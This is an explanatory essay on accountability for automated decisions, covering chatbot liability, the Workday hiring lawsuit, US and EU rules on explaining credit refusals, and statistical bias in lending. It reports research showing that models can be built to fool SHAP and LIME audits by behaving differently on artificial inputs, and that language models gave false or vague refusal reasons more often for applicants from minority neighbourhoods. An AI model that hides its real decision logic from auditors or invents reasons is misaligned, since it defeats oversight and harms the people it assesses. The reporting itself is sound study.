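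The person supervising a self-driving car should answer for her own conduct, but not in place of the deployer, because she usually cannot explain the car's design and has no power to change it. Punishing her may make other drivers more attentive for a while, but it does not make the cars themselves safer. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 largely protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself.

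Third parties can become crumple zones too. Google blamed human drivers for nearly all the accidents its test cars had between 2015 and 2017. But a surprising number were rear-end collisions, and Elish suggests the cars may have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected. If so, the drivers behind took the blame for a misunderstanding the Google cars had contributed to.

### The airline and its chatbot

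After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could book at the normal price and claim back the difference within 90 days, but the airline's policy required passengers to apply before booking, according to ACS's *Businesses liable for AI chatbot mistakes*. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

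Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. In February 2024 he awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

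The tribunal was right to hold Air Canada responsible, because the airline chose the chatbot, put it in front of customers, could test it and could pay the refund. However, the case is a weaker precedent for AI than its fame suggests. According to a report that Sookman cites, the chatbot did not use AI, in which case the tribunal was applying existing law to conventional software.

Moffatt also claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care. He won this point easily because the airline gave the tribunal no information about its chatbot. Sookman points out that a better-prepared company could describe how it trained and tested the system and argue that the wrong answer was not negligent. It might also rely on a disclaimer in its terms of service. A customer who was just as badly misled could then lose. This would be a small example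 of Matthias's gap, because the customer would bear the loss from the machine's mistake even though the company had taken care. A rule that bound companies to what their chatbots tell customers, whether or not they had taken care, would close the gap.

Moffatt also had the advantage of being the airline's customer. The tribunal based the airline's duty of care on their commercial relationship as service provider and customer, and many affected people have no such relationship. A rejected job applicant has bought nothing from the employer and has probably never dealt with the company that wrote the employer's software.

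### Many hands and one rejection

The law firm Pinsent Masons expects courts to place the risk on the companies that use AI, at least initially and especially when consumers sue. Its lawyers think cases will be more complicated when one company develops a tool and others use it.

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the underlying difficulty *the problem of many hands*. Her example was the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in the 1980s. If a technician typed a particular incorrect series of commands too quickly, the machine delivered radiation but indicated that it had not, so the technician gave another dose. Elish notes that the technicians did not become a crumple zone, partly because investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer before the press reported it. But the manufacturer's programmers and executives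 had each contributed only part of the machine, so it was hard to hold any of them individually responsible.

Several companies are often involved in a single AI system, as Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). A lender might buy a product from one firm that built it on a model rented from a second firm and run on a third firm's servers. Each company can see only a short way along this chain, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. The lender may be unable to explain the model, and the firm that trained it may not know it is being used for loans.

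A hiring lawsuit is now testing how American law handles this. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that every one rejected him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday and none of the employers. This makes sense from his side, since any single employer could plausibly have preferred someone else, but the rejections all have the software in common.

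Workday replied that anti-discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that it is neither. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers. But the statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. If Workday's customers had handed it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates, as Mobley alleged, it could be liable as their agent.

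Lin asked Workday's lawyer to consider a vendor that deliberately designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers' knowledge. The lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew about the screening. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for the discrimination.

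This gap has a different cause from the one Matthias described, because the vendor in the example knows exactly what its tool will do. Nobody is liable because one company has the knowledge and another makes the decision, and the law can fix that by covering both. Lin also refused to treat software differently from people. An earlier court had held a benefits administrator liable for a scheme that paid women smaller pensions. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

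In 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over forty and invite them to join his age discrimination claim. Workday said at that stage that it did not recommend or screen anyone. Lin answered in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that Workday's website advertised AI-driven "job recommendations" and that one of its tools rates how well an applicant's skills match a job, from "strong" to "low". According to the law firm Proskauer, Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period.

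The court has ruled against Workday several times since then. It allowed job applicants to bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, so they can challenge a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages older people without proving that anyone intended it. In June 2026 Lin let claims under California law go ahead for applicants nationwide because Workday has its headquarters in the state, as Miller reported in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (2026). In July she refused to let the company appeal on the age claims before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

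The latest dispute is over whether the applicants can sue together. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to reject their proposed class actions and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions. It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on. It also argues that for most of the people in the age group, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. She has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anybody.

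Some of these arguments are reasonable, since features that an employer never switched on cannot have harmed the people who applied there. But applicants cannot see an employer's settings, so they depend on Workday and its customers for the evidence they need to sue them.

Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. Most applications fail wherever people send them, so we can learn little from this about whether the tools make things worse for older applicants. That would require comparing success rates by age, and Workday says the data it handed over contains no ages.

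If Workday wins, the applicants will have to sue one at a time and work out who was responsible for each job, which hardly anyone will do over a single rejection.

Cranefield and Oren describe a chart that managers use to assign work within a company, in which several people can be responsible for a task but only one is accountable for it. A person affected by an AI system's decision needs something similar across companies. The deployer should answer to her first, because it chose the system, has her file and can usually reverse the decision. It can then use its contract to get answers and money from the developer, which she cannot do. But she also needs to be able to pursue the developer directly, because the deployer may not know what the developer has built and may prefer not to ask.

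## The reasons a refused borrower is given

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending, to require lenders to tell applicants why they were refused. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the detailed rules, says in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. Congress also wanted applicants to learn how to improve their credit, and to be able to correct a lender that had acted on wrong information.

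### What the letter has to contain

A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it turns her down, it must write to her and either give its specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, it has another 30 days to reply. A lender must send the same letter, called an adverse action notice, when it closes a customer's account or rejects a customer's request for a higher credit limit.

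The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* prints Regulation B's rules on explaining a refusal, with an official commentary. The lender must give its principal reasons, and it can't just tell the applicant that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. It must name factors that it scored. It must include a principal reason even if the connection with repaying a loan looks odd. The CFPB gives the age of the applicant's car as an example.

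In 2023 the CFPB applied this to lenders that study people's shopping. It considered "purchasing history" and "disfavored business patronage" too vague, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023). The lender would have to add details such as the type of shop, its location or what the person bought.

A refusal letter can be lawful and still tell the borrower little. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people can guess that a short residence counts against them, but the age of a car is harder to interpret, because an old car could suggest either poverty or thrift. The CFPB also thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. That makes sense for a scorecard with ten factors,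 but a machine-learning model may use hundreds, and the top four may explain only a small part of the refusal.

Not every refused borrower gets written reasons. When a couple applies together, the lender has to notify only one of them. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give its reasons orally.

Regulation B deals quite well with decisions that combine a model and a person. If an application passes the scoring stage but a loan officer rejects it, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the review.

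### Where the lender got its data

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds further rights, which also cover insurance and employment decisions, as the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains. But these rights depend on who supplied the information. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a rental record. Suppose a bank refuses someone because she has often paid her rent late:

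| Where the bank learned this | What it must tell her, besides its reasons | How she can dispute the record under the FCRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A credit bureau or tenant-screening company | The company's name, her right to a free copy of her file, and any credit score the bank used | She complains to the company, which normally has 30 days to investigate |
| Her landlord, directly | That she has 60 days to ask what kind of information it was | No set procedure |
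| Her own account at the bank | Nothing more | No set procedure |

The late payments are the same in every row, but the applicant has a good way to correct a mistake in only one of them. A lender that switches from buying reports to analysing its own customers' accounts may make better decisions, but those customers lose some of their rights.

A lender that uses a credit score must also disclose up to four factors that lowered it, or five if recent credit inquiries are among them. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* makes clear that these factors are no substitute for the lender's own reasons. For example, a short credit history may have lowered a borrower's score, while the bank refused her because of her income.

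The right to see the file matters because credit files contain many mistakes. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help. About a quarter found an error that might have affected their scores, and about a fifth got a credit bureau to change their report. The changes moved about one in twenty participants into a better risk category, which could have meant a cheaper loan.

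That study is old, and recent complaint figures don't reliably show how much has changed since. Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* that complaints to the CFPB rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025. But the totals don't measure errors, and the agency blames credit repair firms and social media influencers for abusing the system.

The woman whose file contained a namesake's default would do fairly well under these rules at first. The bank would have to tell her that it refused her because of unpaid debts and name the bureau that reported them. She could then get her file, find the default and dispute it with the bureau. But even if the bureau deleted it, neither law would oblige the bank to reconsider her application. She would have to apply again, perhaps after the house she wanted had been sold. American law also gives her no right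 to discuss the decision with the bank.

Her dispute with the bureau also has less regulatory guidance behind it than it did. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the documents the agency withdrew in May 2025, including an opinion on bureaus that match records to people by name only and a document on how bureaus should investigate disputes. The FCRA itself still requires reasonable procedures.

### From a score to a reason

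Even when the data are correct, a lender has some freedom in how it turns a score into the short list of reasons it must give. Suppose a bank adds up points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 400. One applicant gets 325. The averages in this invented scorecard are for people who narrowly passed.

| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Average | Below maximum | Below average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
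| Payment history | 150 | 220 | 190 | 70 | 40 |
| Credit use | 90 | 200 | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| Length of history | 40 | 120 | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| Recent inquiries | 45 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 325 | 590 | 425 | 265 | 100 |

Credit use is the share of her card limits that she has borrowed, so she gets more points if she owes less. If the bank compares her with a perfect applicant, its top two reasons are credit use and length of history. If it compares her with the average, they are length of history and payment history. So a bank that listed only two reasons could mention her card balances or leave them out, depending on which comparison it used.

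The CFPB says a lender can compare the applicant with the average for people at or slightly above the cut-off, as in the last column, or with the average for all applicants. It can use another method, such as comparing her with the maximum, only if the results are substantially similar to those of one of these two. But these two methods can give different results. If applicants as a whole averaged 160 points for payment history, 110 for credit use and 55 for length of history, this applicant would be furthest behind on credit use, which comes third in the table.

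She also needs to know how to get the loan, and the reasons may mislead her about that. She is 75 points short. A perfect payment history would add only 70, so she could spend years fixing one of the main problems the bank cited and the bank would still refuse her. A perfect score for length of history would add 80, but she can only wait for that. Paying down her cards could add up to 110, and she might manage it in a few months.

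The bank may not have made a mistake. It told her what set her apart from people it approved, and Regulation B does not require it to say what would change its decision.

### Shapley values

Anyone can read the points off a scorecard, but a machine-learning model may not have separate points for each factor, because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Many lenders deal with this by using *Shapley values*. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley invented them in 1953 to divide the winnings from a game among players who contributed different amounts. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 with a method called SHAP.

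A lender can calculate Shapley values by starting with the model's score for an average applicant, changing the factors one at a time to the real applicant's values, and recording how much the score moves at each step. The result can depend on the order, so the lender repeats this for every possible order and averages the movements for each factor. These averages always add up to the difference between the average applicant's score and the real applicant's.

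The order makes no difference for the scorecard. The applicant's Shapley values, measured from the average, are −50 for length of history, −40 for payment history, −10 for credit use and 0 for inquiries. They add up to −100, the difference between 425 and 325. If we measured from a perfect applicant instead, we would get the figures in the "below maximum" column with minus signs. So we still have to decide whom to compare her with when we use Shapley values.

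Suppose a model deducts 60 points from anyone who has both a short history and heavily used cards, but nothing from people with only one of these problems. If we change the history first, the score stays the same, and then changing the card use lowers it by 60. If we change the card use first, the score falls only when we change the history. Averaging over the two orders gives each factor a Shapley value of −30. Yet the applicant would recover all 60 points by paying down her cards. The equal split fairly describes what caused the loss, but it understates what she can do about it.

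Thirty factors give more than a billion combinations of real and average values, so for many models the software only samples them. Some of these combinations describe people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with fifteen years of credit history.

Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited these imaginary people in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), which also covers LIME, another popular explanation method. They built models that discriminated when the data looked like a real person's but used a harmless rule when the data looked artificial. Because the explanation software relied heavily on artificial cases, it often reported the harmless factor as the important one. Few banks are likely to go to this much trouble, but a regulator who suspects a bank of hiding its reasons should not rely on the bank's own explanations.

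Honest lenders can also get different reasons for the same refusal from different tools. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared several explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), using data that included German credit records. The methods often gave different results for which factors mattered most, and data scientists tended to use rules of thumb to choose between them.

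Tests in lending have been more encouraging. In 2022 the research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested tools from seven companies, along with some free ones, on consumer credit models. Some tools were good at finding factors that had contributed to a refusal, but quality varied and none was best at everything.

A lender can avoid much of this uncertainty by using a model simple enough for people to read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that organisations should do this for high-stakes decisions, because complicated models are often no more accurate on well-organised data like credit records. If she is right about a particular lender's data, using a complicated model gives its applicants worse explanations for very little benefit. Even with a simple model, the lender still has to choose what to compare the applicant with.

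### What would have changed the decision

Counterfactual explanations give the applicant the advice that the list of reasons left out. Using the scorecard, the bank could tell her that it would have approved her if she had scored 165 for credit use instead of 90, and how much she would need to pay off to reach that score. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularised these explanations in 2017, partly because a company can give them without revealing how the rest of its model works.

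A borrower can usually reach the cut-off in more than one way. Another 40 points for payment history and 35 for credit use would also be enough, so the bank has to decide which way to describe. Software can look for the smallest change, but a change that looks small in the data may be very hard to make. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that a change can also affect other factors. For example, someone who moves to a better-paid job raises her income but shortens her time with her current employer, and a lender may count both.

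The advice can be unstable too. In 2021 Slack and colleagues showed that a developer could build a model that gave very different counterfactuals after slight changes to someone's data. A more ordinary problem is that lenders retrain their models. Kaivalya Rawal, Ece Kamar and Himabindu Lakkaraju found in 2020 that advice based on an old model often stopped working once a new one replaced it. An applicant could spend a year doing what the bank suggested and still be refused under the new model.

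A bank could fix this by promising to approve her if she paid off the stated amount within a set period, such as a year, and nothing else got worse. The bank could lose money on the loan if there were good reasons for the new model's refusal, but without the promise she bears all the risk of following the bank's advice.

Most of these tests used datasets rather than people who had just been refused a loan. They show how explanations can go wrong, but give little evidence of how many real applicants use explanations to get credit.

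### Models that the lender cannot explain

In Circular 2022-03 the CFPB told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own model was no defence. Lenders that used methods such as SHAP to explain a model's decisions had to check that the explanations were accurate, which the CFPB thought might be impossible for some models.

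The CFPB lists the circular as guidance withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with the 2023 circular on vague reasons. Liput (2026), who runs a risk management company for the mortgage industry, reports in the trade article *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the agency issued a "Circular 2026-03" with much the same content on 5 May 2026. But the CFPB's *Guidance* index, last updated on 15 June 2026, shows nothing from that year. The document Liput describes is so similar to Circular 2022-03 that the number and date are probably wrong.

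The circular was one of 67 documents that the agency withdrew together. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, complained that many of them went beyond the law or burdened companies. He did not criticise this circular in particular, and he called the withdrawals "not necessarily final".

Regulation B still requires lenders to give accurate principal reasons, with no exception for complicated models. When House Democrats asked what standards AI lending needed, the National Consumer Law Center argued in August 2026 that existing law already required lenders to explain decisions made with AI (NCLC 2026). A lender that tells a court its model is too complex to explain should therefore still lose. However, the CFPB is less likely to take that lender to court, because Vought also announced that the agency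 would limit its enforcement to what the statutes require.

### Scores and explanations in Europe

When a computer makes a significant decision about someone without human involvement, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets that person obtain meaningful information about the logic behind it, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the result. Credit agencies could avoid these duties by arguing that they only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision, much as Workday argues about employers. The bank often didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

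The EU's Court of Justice largely closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. The agency then has to answer for the score. But an applicant can't easily tell how strongly the lender relied on the score. A lender that weighs it against other evidence falls outside the ruling, and others may claim to do so when they don't.

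In February 2025, the court explained what people are entitled to learn. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because the customer could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that the company might describe how different data would have changed the result, known as a counterfactual explanation.

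This is more than an American lender has to provide, since Regulation B lets the lender leave out how a factor counted. But the American applicant automatically gets either the reasons or instructions for obtaining them, while the Austrian customer had to request an explanation and then fight for it in court.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people significantly harmed by a decision that a company made using a high-risk AI system's output. They can ask the company to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring is one of the high-risk uses. The right applies even when a person makes the final decision, so it covers some banks that the SCHUFA ruling does not. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

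Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but borrowers may find it hard to use before 2 December 2027. The "digital omnibus", a set of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the main rules for high-risk systems like credit scoring until then. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so on a literal reading its date has not changed. But the postponed chapter includes the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until that rule applies.

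The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, may help borrowers sooner. When a lender has assessed someone by automated means, she has the right to ask the lender itself for a person to explain the assessment, listen to her side and review the decision. The woman with the wrong default has no such right in America.

### Secrets and gaming

SCHUFA had told the person who complained their score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it kept the weights secret. Companies invest a lot in their models and reasonably fear that competitors will copy them. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court reached a sensible compromise in which a company that claims secrecy must show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant can see. National law can't require that such information always be kept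 from the applicant.

Most refused borrowers don't need to know the secret parts of a scoring model. A competitor learns almost nothing from a letter that mentions a short credit history. FICO publishes rough weights for its main factors, including 35% for payment history and 30% for the amounts people owe, and most American lenders still use its scores.

Precise counterfactuals reveal more about a lender's model. Ulrich Aïvodji, Alexandre Bolot and Sébastien Gambs showed in 2020 that someone who collects enough of them can build a close copy of a model. A lender can make this difficult by limiting how many answers it gives each person, so the risk does not justify refusing to answer an ordinary applicant.

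A more serious objection is that applicants who know the rules will game the model. Lenders worry that they will change what it measures without becoming more likely to repay. Some Americans with short credit histories have paid strangers to add them as users on old credit card accounts, so that the accounts' long histories appear in their own files. In 2007 FICO planned to stop counting accounts on which someone was only an additional user. It later backed down, partly because many additional users were the account holders' spouses.

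But lenders should welcome some of the changes people make in response to an explanation. If the applicant on 325 points pays down her credit cards, she owes less money and is probably a safer borrower. Whether an explanation invites cheating therefore depends on how easily people can fake the factors the lender has chosen.

Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tested this in Kenya, in an experiment they described in 2020. They paid people according to how an algorithm classified their phone use and told some of them how it worked. People changed how they used their phones to earn more. When participants knew the rules, an algorithm designed to account for this behaviour did better than an ordinary one. A lender can similarly give less weight to whatever is easy to fake, though it may lose some accuracy.

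The case for secrecy is strongest in detecting fraud. A fraudster who learns what gave him away will avoid it the next time he commits fraud. The AI Act understandably exempts fraud detection software from its high-risk category for credit, but that software also stops some honest people, who cannot use Article 86 to find out why.

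## Discrimination in lending that no single applicant can see

An accurate refusal letter lets a borrower check her own case, but some discrimination shows up only when someone compares thousands of cases. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups, and approves 600 from the first group and 450 from the second. It refuses anyone who has moved house twice in the past year. This rule alone accounts for 20 refusals in the first group and 120 in the second, where more people rent.

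All 140 of these people get a letter that accurately gives their length of residence as the reason. But none of them can tell from their own letter that the rule excludes six times as many people from one group as from the other. Without the rule, the lender would have approved 620 and 570 people from the two groups, and the gap in approvals would have been two-thirds smaller.

The lender still has a good reason for the rule if people who move often are much worse at repaying. But if they repay as reliably as everyone else, the lender is turning away good customers, mostly from one group, and may not know it.

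### What the four-fifths rule misses

The lender approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, so the second rate is 75% of the first. That is below the four-fifths threshold pymetrics applied when testing its hiring models. A committee advising California's employment regulator proposed the threshold in the early 1970s, and federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as a rough guide to which employers to examine more closely. People now apply it to lending too, where it has serious weaknesses.

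The ratio doesn't account for the number of applicants. A lender that approves eight of ten people from one group and six of ten from another also has a ratio of 75%, but the difference is only two people. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the invented lender's less than once in a billion times.

The result also depends on whether we count approvals or refusals. In 2023, American lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants for conventional home-purchase mortgages, according to figures cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). If we treat everyone else as approved, the approval rate for Black applicants was 89% of the rate for White applicants, which passes easily, but their refusal rate was nearly three times as high.

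Most importantly, the rule ignores who would have repaid. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) points out that relatively low approval rates may simply reflect differences in creditworthiness. If 600 people in the first group and 450 in the second would have repaid, the invented lender may have judged everyone correctly. If 600 people in each group would have repaid, it must have refused at least 150 good borrowers in the second group. The ratio is 75% in both cases, so it is a reason to investigate a lender but does not prove discrimination.

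### Separating risk from race

In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace found a way to compare mortgage interest rates that removes the effect of default risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many American mortgages, protect lenders against default in return for a fee. The fee depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. Once a lender has paid the fee, it no longer bears the risk of default, so that risk can't explain why two borrowers with the same fee pay different interest rates.

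In a 2019 version of the paper, Black and Latino borrowers paid interest rates about 0.079 percentage points higher than comparable borrowers when they bought a home. On a loan of $300,000, that is $237 a year, which few people would notice. The gap was about 40% smaller at lenders that used algorithms than at those that dealt with borrowers face to face.

The final version, published in 2022, was less encouraging about algorithms. On the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought, algorithmic lenders had gaps similar to those of other lenders. Their gaps were smaller on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which helps people with small down payments. The researchers estimated that the differences across both kinds of loan cost Black and Latino borrowers more than $450 million a year.

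Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo disputed this kind of evidence in 2021, because a gap in interest rates doesn't always mean a gap in the total price. American borrowers can pay more upfront for a lower rate. In the federally insured loans that Bhutta and Hizmo studied, Black and Hispanic borrowers had higher rates but had paid less upfront, and the two differences cancelled out.

Better predictions can also widen the gaps in interest rates between groups. Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tarun Ramadorai and Ansgar Walther examined almost 10 million mortgages from 2009 to 2013 in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022). They trained a traditional statistical model and a machine-learning model to predict who would default, then simulated a market in which lenders used each. With machine learning, lenders would approve slightly more people, and the gaps in approval rates would shrink a little. But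 the gaps in interest rates would grow, because Black and Hispanic borrowers would gain less from the new model than White borrowers. This was mostly because the model was better at fitting complicated patterns of risk, and much less because it could predict race from other data.

A lender can defend those higher rates as accurate only if its model estimates each group's risk correctly. Coots and colleagues analysed an online lending platform's own data on 79,251 personal loans from 2019 and found that the platform's model got one group's risk wrong.

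Coots and colleagues compared the lender's profits from each group rather than how often each group defaulted. A lender that prices risk accurately charges riskier borrowers more, so it should earn about the same return from each group. Default rates would have been misleading because they can differ even when the lender uses the same cut-off for everybody. Suppose a lender accepts everyone with less than a 10% chance of default. If most accepted borrowers in one group have a 2% risk and most in another have an 8% risk, the second group will default more often.

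This platform earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, because its model overestimated women's risk and charged them too much. The model underestimated Black borrowers' risk and charged them too little, so the platform earned 7.7% on their loans, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. A woman who compared her rate with a friend's could not have discovered that the model overcharged women, because she would have needed to know how thousands of other people repaid their loans.

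The study is limited because the researchers had to estimate race and gender from people's names and addresses, and because the profit figures leave out anyone the platform refused. Coots and colleagues show that the platform could correct its mistakes by including race and gender in the model, but fair lending law forbids that.

### Language models and loan files

Researchers have recently begun to test how language models judge loan applications. They can give a model the same application twice with one detail changed. Kun traces such tests to older studies in which two people who were very similar but differed in, for example, ethnicity approached the same landlord.

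*Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, a 2025 simulation, stated the applicant's race in the prompt. The mortgage test in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used typically Black or White names instead. In *MASCA* (2025), a small test of several language-model agents working together, 14 of 115 decisions changed when the researchers switched the applicant from male to female.

Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 mortgage applications that lenders had refused in 2023 and gave two versions of each to four small, freely available models. The first version described the applicant's real neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The second used figures for a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same, and neither version gave the applicant's name or race.

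Three of the four models refused the first version more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications but only 34.0% of the versions with a White neighbourhood.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons, which an auditor who looked only at approvals would have missed. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it cited "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the White versions. An applicant can't correct or dispute "Other". A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history more often in some minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit history. A lender that copied this into its refusal letters would give a false reason more often to people from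 those neighbourhoods.

Telling the models to be fair had mixed results. Instructing Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 percentage points to 5.6, but instructing it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Across the four models, a general instruction to be unbiased made the disparity in "Other" more common. Donald Bowen and colleagues got better results in 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo, a much larger model, when they stated each applicant's race. A simple instruction to avoid bias removed the gap in approvals, but not all of the gap in interest rates.

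These tests are poor evidence of how often real lenders discriminate. The models in the neighbourhood test were much smaller than those lenders are likely to use, and nobody checked the models' decisions. The applications also lacked credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. But the tests give auditors a good reason to compare the explanations as well as the approvals.

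### Auditors and what they ask

Auditors can hold a lender to account for problems that no individual applicant can see, and they may find patterns that the lender has missed. American lenders generally can't record an applicant's race except for mortgages, so a lender that wants to check whether its car loans treat racial groups equally has to estimate each applicant's race first.

The audit of pymetrics shows how much an audit's findings depend on the questions the auditors ask. The company trained a separate model for each client and tested it for fairness before delivery. Wilson and colleagues saw the code, and the company's staff helped them understand it. The auditors checked the fairness test and looked for hidden assumptions about the data that could make its results wrong.

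Pymetrics passed the audit, but the audit did not test whether its models selected people who would be good at the job. A company that chose candidates by lottery would also pass the four-fifths test. Rejected candidates might well have pointed this out if the audit had included a debate with them. Pymetrics also paid for the audit, although the auditors were free to publish bad results.

Abeba Birhane and colleagues warn of "audit-washing", in which powerful organisations use audits to look accountable without being so. For example, a mortgage lender could hire an auditor to calculate its approval ratio, get a result of 89% and advertise that it had passed an independent fairness test. The claim would be true, even if the lender refused Black applicants three times as often and had no good reason for it. Kun concludes from their work that auditors should decide why they are assessing a system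 and what they want to achieve, as well as how to measure it.

A lender is less able to use an audit as cover if someone else chooses the questions and can act on the answers. Kun cites the British data protection regulator, which fined TikTok in 2023 for misusing children's data. American regulators' power to act on unequal patterns in lending has recently become much weaker.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

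For almost fifty years, Regulation B allowed disparate impact claims, which do not require proof that a lender meant to discriminate. A borrower suing the invented lender would have had to show that a particular practice, such as the rule about moving house, caused a statistically significant disparity. The lender would then have had to justify the rule. Coots and colleagues say the only business justification courts have accepted in lending is that a practice helps to judge creditworthiness. Even then, the lender could have lost if another method worked as well and excluded fewer people from the disadvantaged group.

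The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule in force since 21 July, states that ECOA does not provide for claims based only on a practice's unequal effects. On the Bureau's reading, a neutral-looking practice now breaks the law only if the lender designed or applied it as a substitute for race, sex or another protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people on that basis. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who can join special credit programmes.

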